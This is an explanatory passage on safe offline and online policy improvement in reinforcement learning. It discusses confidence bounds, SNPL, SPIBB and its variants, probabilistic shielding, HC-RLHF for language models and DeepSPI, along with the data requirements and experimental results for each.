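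SEA never fell below its baseline in the experiments. When clicks were almost random, it never deployed a new policy on two of the three ranking datasets, and a less cautious method learned more. Jagerman and colleagues also tested a version that compared the two estimated averages without any margin, and it too stayed safe and often earned more reward. The confidence bounds reduced reward somewhat in these experiments and prevented no visible harm, although a few datasets are weak evidence about rare failures.

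Companies often have thousands of candidate policies and more than one outcome to protect. Splitting the data between selection and testing leaves less for each, while dividing the permitted error among all the candidates (a Bonferroni correction) makes every test very strict. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by adding noise to the selection. Its algorithm takes the lowest of each candidate's safety bounds, adds random noise and keeps the candidate if the result clears a noisy threshold. The noise limits how much any one observation can affect the selection, so the algorithm can reuse the same data for the final test, at a slightly stricter error level. It then computes joint bounds for the few remaining candidates and, among those that pass on every protected outcome, picks the one with the best estimated performance on the goal. If none passes, it returns the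 baseline.

Cho and colleagues tested this on data from a trial of text-message notifications, with 2,949 candidate policies. A new policy had to retain users at least as well as the baseline and raise costs by no more than 50 per cent. With 12,000 observations, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99.3 per cent of runs, while the best rival method did so in 34 per cent. On synthetic data, SNPL returned a new policy in only about 20 per cent of runs, compared with 54 to 63 per cent for the Bonferroni correction. The noise seems to help only in some settings, and the method covers single decisions, not long episodes.

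### Why long episodes need so much data

The restriction to single decisions avoids the worst weakness of importance sampling. Take a problem with two actions, where the new policy chooses each with probability 0.5 and the old one chose the first with probability 0.1. The average squared weight for one step is

0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9)² ≈ 2.8.

If every step is like this, the averages multiply across steps. Each extra step then nearly triples the data needed for a given precision, and after 20 steps the average squared weight is about 750 million. Capping the weights keeps the lower bound valid but doesn't make up for the missing data, so the bound may be far below the true value.

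Small changes take much less data to test. If the old policy chose each of two actions with probability 0.5 and the new one chooses the first with probability 0.55, the factor is only 1.01 per step. It grows to about 1.2 over 20 steps, which is easily manageable, but to about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. In short episodes, a sequence of small updates, as in Daedalus, can therefore work when one large change would be impossible to certify.

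Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, avoid whole-trajectory weights by estimating a model of the transition probabilities from the log. They generate new trajectories from this model and use the variation among repeated estimates to build a confidence interval. The log can consist of fragments, because the model joins them. The variance of such an estimate adds up over the steps, and each step's share depends on how often the two policies reach the same state and action. That share can still be large where the old policy rarely reached that state and action. The method also needs a finite set of states and actions, and its guarantee is asymptotic, so the error rate approaches δ only as the log grows.

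A generative model can also produce extra trajectories. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) average the returns of synthetic trajectories and use real ones to correct the model's bias. A second method gives an interval for one starting state, such as patients at the same stage of a disease. They report that the intervals covered the true values in tests that included simulated sepsis treatment and robot control. But the correction relies on importance weights, so long episodes remain difficult. They sometimes clip the largest weights, and their theory doesn't account for the resulting bias. When returns are non-negative, clipping is harmless at the lower end of an interval, as in the 2015 bound, but it can make the upper end too low.

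Asymptotic guarantees can fail when data are scarce. In the text-message trial, Cho and colleagues found that one data-splitting method with such a guarantee had an error rate of up to 44 per cent with 500 or fewer observations, when the permitted rate was 10 per cent.

### A good average with rare disasters

Suppose a new policy scores 0.9 in 99 per cent of episodes and 0 in the other 1 per cent, which end in disaster. Its average score is 0.891, which beats a policy that always scores 0.8, and more data would only increase the confidence with which it is certified.

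The obvious reply is to bound the rate of disasters directly. An analyst can give each episode a score of 1 if it was clean and 0 if it ended in disaster, and then apply the same methods to that score. Capping still errs on the cautious side, because it lowers the estimated proportion of clean episodes. (Capping a score that counted disasters would make the policy look safer than it is.)

That reply is correct, but it requires a lot of data. If the disaster rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of n clean episodes would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent only at about n = 3,000. Certifying a rate below that at 95 per cent confidence therefore takes about 3,000 clean episodes, even when the analyst collects them by running the new policy, and the certificate was supposed to avoid running an untested policy that many times.

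Old data can replace those runs, but it can take many more episodes. If no importance weight can exceed b, the new policy's disaster rate is at most b times the old policy's. For the rover, b is 10, and the disaster rate is 10 per cent under the new policy and 1 per cent under the old one. To certify a rate below 1 in 1,000 for the new policy with this b, the analyst would need about 30,000 episodes from the old policy without a disaster, and with the twenty-step weight of 9.5 × 10¹³, no log would be long enough.

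### The same test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply a held-out test to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their method, HC-RLHF, belongs to the *Seldonian framework*, a general form of the approach in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user defines a measure of harm g, for which any value above zero is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

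Pr(g(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

It may return "No Solution Found", which counts as safe.

HC-RLHF learns a helpfulness score and a harm score from people's comparisons of responses. It trains a candidate model to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of average harm below a threshold. It then tests the candidate on separate prompts, and the candidate passes if its average harm score plus a statistical margin is below the threshold.

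Chittepu and colleagues define harm as the average score of the new model's responses, so their test must score fresh responses from that model. (Their pseudocode doesn't include this sampling step, but the proof requires it.) This makes the test on-policy, unlike evaluation on old data. It therefore needs no importance weights, which would involve multiplying together a ratio for every word or word fragment in a response. Fresh sampling is convenient for a language model because a laboratory can generate thousands of responses without showing them to anyone, whereas a rover has to drive on a slope to test a policy there.

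In 30 trials with the smallest model, with the allowed failure rate set at 10 per cent (δ = 0.1), HC-RLHF never returned a model that failed the harm criterion. If the trials were independent, this result would rule out a failure rate above about 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so it only just supports the guarantee. The proof assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for a test set of 4,000 prompts.

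The larger uncertainty comes from the score, because HC-RLHF certifies the average output of a learned cost model. If that model misses some kind of harm, the test will miss it too. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) addresses a related problem with an algorithm that offers performance guarantees without direct access to the true reward.

Even with a perfect cost model, very safe answers to most prompts can offset dangerous answers to a few when costs are averaged. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and penalise violations on each prompt separately during training. That changes what the model learns, but certifying the model against rare harms would still require the large samples calculated above. It would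 also require the prompts to stay the same after release, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

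## Keeping the baseline policy where data are scarce

A held-out test accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. If the policy improves on the baseline in forty states but chooses an action with little data behind it in another, the test must either accept that action or reject the improvements too. SPIBB, a method from Laroche and colleagues, instead works action by action and changes the baseline policy only where the log contains enough data.

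### One state, four actions

The algorithm first counts how often each state-action pair appears in the log. Pairs that appear fewer than N∧ times, a threshold chosen by the user, go into the *bootstrapped set*. (Bootstrapping here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling the log.) The algorithm then builds a model of the environment, using the frequencies in the log as probabilities, and looks for the policy with the highest return in that model while keeping the baseline probability of every pair in the bootstrapped set.

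Here is one state with N∧ = 10. The probabilities and values come from an example by Laroche and colleagues, and the counts are illustrative.

| Action | Times in log | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second | 50 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 40 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first and fourth actions are rare in the data, so they keep their baseline probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The remaining 0.7 goes to whichever of the second and third actions has the higher estimated value. The fourth action has the highest estimated value of all, but SPIBB ignores that estimate because it rests on only two observations. Changing the policy in one state alters the value of reaching that state from others, so the algorithm recomputes all the values and repeats the step until the policy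 stops changing.

The looser variant may reduce the probability of a rare action but never raise it. It drops the first action, which looks bad, and gives the third 0.8. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for this variant, yet it was safer than the original in most of their tests, probably because a decent baseline avoids an action when it is bad, so cutting rare actions usually helps. When they collected the log with a random policy instead, the original did slightly better.

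Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with an error budget ε for each state:

Σₐ e(s, a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

The error e(s, a) shrinks with the square root of the count, so changes to rare actions use up the budget faster. In the table's example, moving probability from the first action to the third uses about two and a half times as much of the budget as moving the same amount from the second to the third. The method, Soft-SPIBB, could even give the promising fourth action a probability slightly above 0.2.

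Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this claim does not hold. They repaired the algorithms and proved the new versions safe, but found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data. A heuristic version performed best in their tests.

### A guarantee that needs millions of observations

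The theorem for the original SPIBB states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) √((2 / N∧) ln(2SA·2ˢ / δ)) − (gain predicted by the model).

V is the largest possible return, S (written as a small ˢ in the exponent) is the number of states, and A is the number of actions. The first term allows for errors in the model, and a large predicted gain can offset this term. For a fixed V, the term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent plans. This is an advantage over importance sampling when episodes are long.

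The drawback of these guarantees is their large constants. Consider a problem with 25 states and 4 actions, where γ = 0.95, V = 1 and δ = 0.05. Before SPIBB, the known way to guarantee a margin of 0.1 was to observe every state-action pair about 8.2 million times. SPIBB removes the need to cover every pair, which matters a great deal in practice because any log has gaps. But its theorem requires an N∧ of about 33 million for the same margin if the model predicts no gain.

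Laroche and colleagues mostly used values of N∧ between 5 and 20 in their experiments. At N∧ = 20, the first term of ζ is about 128. The baseline in their gridworld has a return of 0.4, so at most 0.4 can be lost, and a guarantee that the loss will not exceed about 128 is uninformative. The experiments therefore test a sensible rule of thumb with the same form as the theorem.

Part of the excess comes from the factor 2ˢ, which allows for errors in the probability of every possible *set* of next states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, avoided it by rewriting the problem so that each step has only two possible outcomes. Their bound grows with the logarithm of the number of states. In the 25-state problem it lowers the threshold from 33 million to about 18 million. With 1,000 states, the saving is much larger, from about 900 million to 28 million. (These figures use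 ζ² in the formula, since the restatement by Engelen and colleagues, discussed next, seems to have dropped the square.)

Another approach is to pool data from different actions. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) assumes that it is known which actions share the same outcome probabilities, but not what those probabilities are. Suppose a rover had logged five crossings of each of forty slopes of identical sand. SPIBB would use a separate count of 5 for each of the forty state-action pairs, while pooling would give them a shared count of 200.

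They also prune some actions before looking at any data. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of acting well in the same state, no optimal policy would choose it. Across five simulated environments, with 1,024 runs in each, pooling or pruning reduced the data needed by a factor of up to about 100. A more thorough pruning method was too slow to be practical, with one solver taking six hours to show that a single action could not be pruned.

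Pooling also spreads mistakes, so one unlucky estimate now affects all forty slopes. In three of the environments, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than SPIBB's did. Raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 reduced this effect in a rock-paper-scissors game. Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss stayed within the permitted ζ, but this is weak reassurance because ζ was about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task.

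### How SPIBB did in its worst runs

The theorem can't justify an N∧ of 10, so the justification has to come from experiments. Laroche and colleagues began with a 5 × 5 gridworld in which the agent moves in the chosen direction 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. Reaching the far corner earns a reward of 1. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6.

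They repeated the experiment 100,000 times, each time generating a new log, training a policy with each algorithm and measuring the policy's true expected return. Besides the mean, they reported the 1 per cent CVaR, which is the average over the worst 1,000 runs. This measures how badly an algorithm does when trained on an unlucky log. It is a poor measure of rare disasters in single episodes, because each run contributes only an expected return.

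Ordinary reinforcement learning on the estimated model beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from a large log. Some of the baseline's actions appeared only once or twice in thousands of trajectories, and the algorithm based its policy on those flukes. A method that planned for the worst plausible model was too cautious, and its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

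The looser variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1 per cent of runs. The original did slightly worse, and fell below the baseline only when N∧ was low and the log held 10 trajectories. Another method, which penalised rarely tried actions, matched them on average but had some catastrophic runs on small logs and needed careful tuning. With a penalty setting of 0.002 it behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, and at 0.004 it was too cautious to approach the goal.

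High Confidence Policy Improvement was also nearly safe, but it best balanced safety and performance at δ = 0.9, which allows its guarantee to fail nine times in ten. So in this gridworld, both approaches worked well at settings where their guarantees were very weak.

Laroche and colleagues next generated random problems with 50 states. With a strong baseline, 90 per cent of the way from random to optimal play, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe by 1 per cent CVaR. "Safe" allows for some loss, since they still consider performance good after a drop of half the distance between the baseline and the optimum, which here is only 5 per cent of the distance between random and optimal play. With a poor baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning was both better and safer than SPIBB, because almost any change was an improvement and SPIBB kept repeating the baseline's poor choices until the log was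 large.

The third test was a simulated helicopter with continuous position and speed, which had to leave a square region near a target corner without overspeeding. No state ever recurs in this task, so the algorithm replaced exact counts with a *pseudo-count*, which adds up how close the logged states are to the current one. A neural network estimated the values. A standard network trained on the log did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10 per cent of runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved the average at every threshold from N∧ = 1, and the worst 10 per cent from N∧ = 8. Soft-SPIBB did even better on the same task.

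Each of these results covers 300 runs, but Laroche and colleagues produced those runs by training 15 times on each of 20 logs. Twenty logs are not many for judging how well the method performs on an unlucky log. No theorem covers the neural-network version either.

### Safe compared with what?

SPIBB assumes that the baseline policy is acceptable and limits how far the new policy's reward can fall below the baseline's.

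In the rover example, SPIBB with N∧ = 10 copies the baseline when the log covers 60 outings, because only about 6 of them are crossings. A log of 1,000 outings contains about 100 crossings, which is enough for SPIBB to depart from the baseline. Its policy then crosses every time, because the reward leaves out the harm of losing a rover. The theorem still holds, although the rover is now ten times as likely to get stuck as it was with the smaller log.

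Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to SPIBB and respond by adding a *shield*, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the optimisation begins. Their algorithm builds it from the same log:

1. Put an interval around the estimated probability of each transition. The interval is wide when data are scarce, and all the intervals together contain the true values with high probability.
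2. For each action, compute the probability of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one. Assume that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards and that every probability takes its worst value within its interval.
3. Remove the action if the resulting risk of failure exceeds a threshold θ.

The shield also changes the baseline by splitting the probability of the removed actions equally among the remaining ones in each state. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline.

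With 100 logged crossings, 10 of which ended in the sand, the upper limit on the slope's risk is about 25 per cent. At θ = 0.2 the shield removes *on* and leaves *back*, which the baseline never used. The shielded baseline therefore drives onto the slope, backs off and takes the track. This is much like the recovery check, except that the calculation happens before deployment and the safest policy in the model replaces the trusted one.

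The shield can clear *back* without data only because Galesloot and colleagues assume that someone knows which transitions are possible. Someone must also have labelled the unsafe states and the targets, so a rover whose designers never considered sand would get no protection from it. The theory also requires at least one sufficiently safe action in every state. Where none exists, the implementation allows the least risky action and any others with similar risk, and the guarantee no longer applies.

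They compared SPIBB with and without the shield on four benchmarks: random problems with traps, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a small Pacman maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states. They ran each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce, and with large logs the two versions usually performed similarly. In Pacman, the average of the *worst* 1 per cent of shielded runs beat the average of all unshielded runs at every log size. On the frozen lake, small logs led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

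The baselines in these tests were poor, so the results probably overstate the shield's benefit. Three of them acted at random half the time, and the boat's did so 95 per cent of the time. A baseline that an operator already trusted would contain fewer dangerous actions to remove.

The threshold is also less strict than it looks, because the shield does not count risks the agent has already taken. At θ = 0.2, an agent could take five actions in a row that each carry a 15 per cent risk, if a safe way out remains after each. Its total chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. SOOPER avoids this by deducting past costs from the budget. More data can also loosen the shield. After 1,000 crossings with the same accident rate, the upper limit on the slope's risk falls to about 15 per cent and *on* becomes permissible. For this reason, Galesloot and colleagues saw the shielded baseline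 get worse on larger logs in some benchmarks.

### From one update to many

SPIBB updates the policy once from a fixed log, and the new policy explores only as much as the baseline does. If the baseline takes an action 10 per cent of the time, SPIBB keeps that probability while data on the action are scarce. Repeating the procedure therefore adds examples of the action until there are enough to estimate its value, but an action that the baseline never takes stays at probability zero. The looser variant may stop taking rare actions after one bad estimate, and Laroche and colleagues suggest that it could be the worse choice when learning continues over several rounds.

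SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities, which an operator may not have. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the method to baselines estimated from the log. Galesloot and colleagues estimate the baseline from the frequency of each action in each state. For states that never appear in the log, they assume that the baseline acts at random, so the estimated baseline is a doubtful policy to fall back on in those states.

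Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, carry the idea over to online learning, where the agent keeps collecting data and updating its policy. Counting pairs is hopeless when the states are screen images. Their algorithm, DeepSPI, instead limits how far any action's probability can move in one update:

2 − C ≤ π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) ≤ C, with C between 1 and 2.

With C = 1.1, one update can move an action's probability from 0.2 to between 0.18 and 0.22. A probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.011 in one update, so rare actions stay rare for a while, but about 40 updates could raise it to 0.5. Fresh data arrive between updates, so the agent has some experience of an action before relying on it.

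DeepSPI also trains a model that predicts rewards and next states from a compressed description of the screen. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the true gain from an update is at least the model's predicted gain minus an error term. That term depends on the model's average error on data from the current policy, so the theorem does not require good data on every action in every state.

The theorem's condition is still demanding, because the largest probability ratio must stay below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1 per cent per update. Even with a limit of half a per cent, the theorem multiplies the model's average reward error by about 300,000 if episodes last 1,000 steps on average. The working algorithm doesn't strictly enforce the limit. It uses a technique from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to remove the incentive to exceed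 the limit, but the policy can still exceed it.

A small maze shows why the compressed description matters. Two corridors end in similar cells, but moving up from the last cell brings a large reward in one corridor and a severe penalty in the other. PPO gave both cells the same description and learned to always move right, with a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI learned to distinguish the two cells and reached a return of about 8.

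Delgrange and colleagues then ran DeepSPI on 57 Atari games, with random delays at the start and a 30 per cent chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. Its aggregate scores were higher than those of PPO and of DeepMDP, which trains a similar model without limiting how far that training can shift the policy. When they trained a policy entirely on trajectories generated by the model, its median score was lower than those of PPO and DeepMDP. The aggregate scores are good evidence that cautious updates need not slow learning, but they don't measure how often an update made a policy worse, which the theorem is meant to limit.
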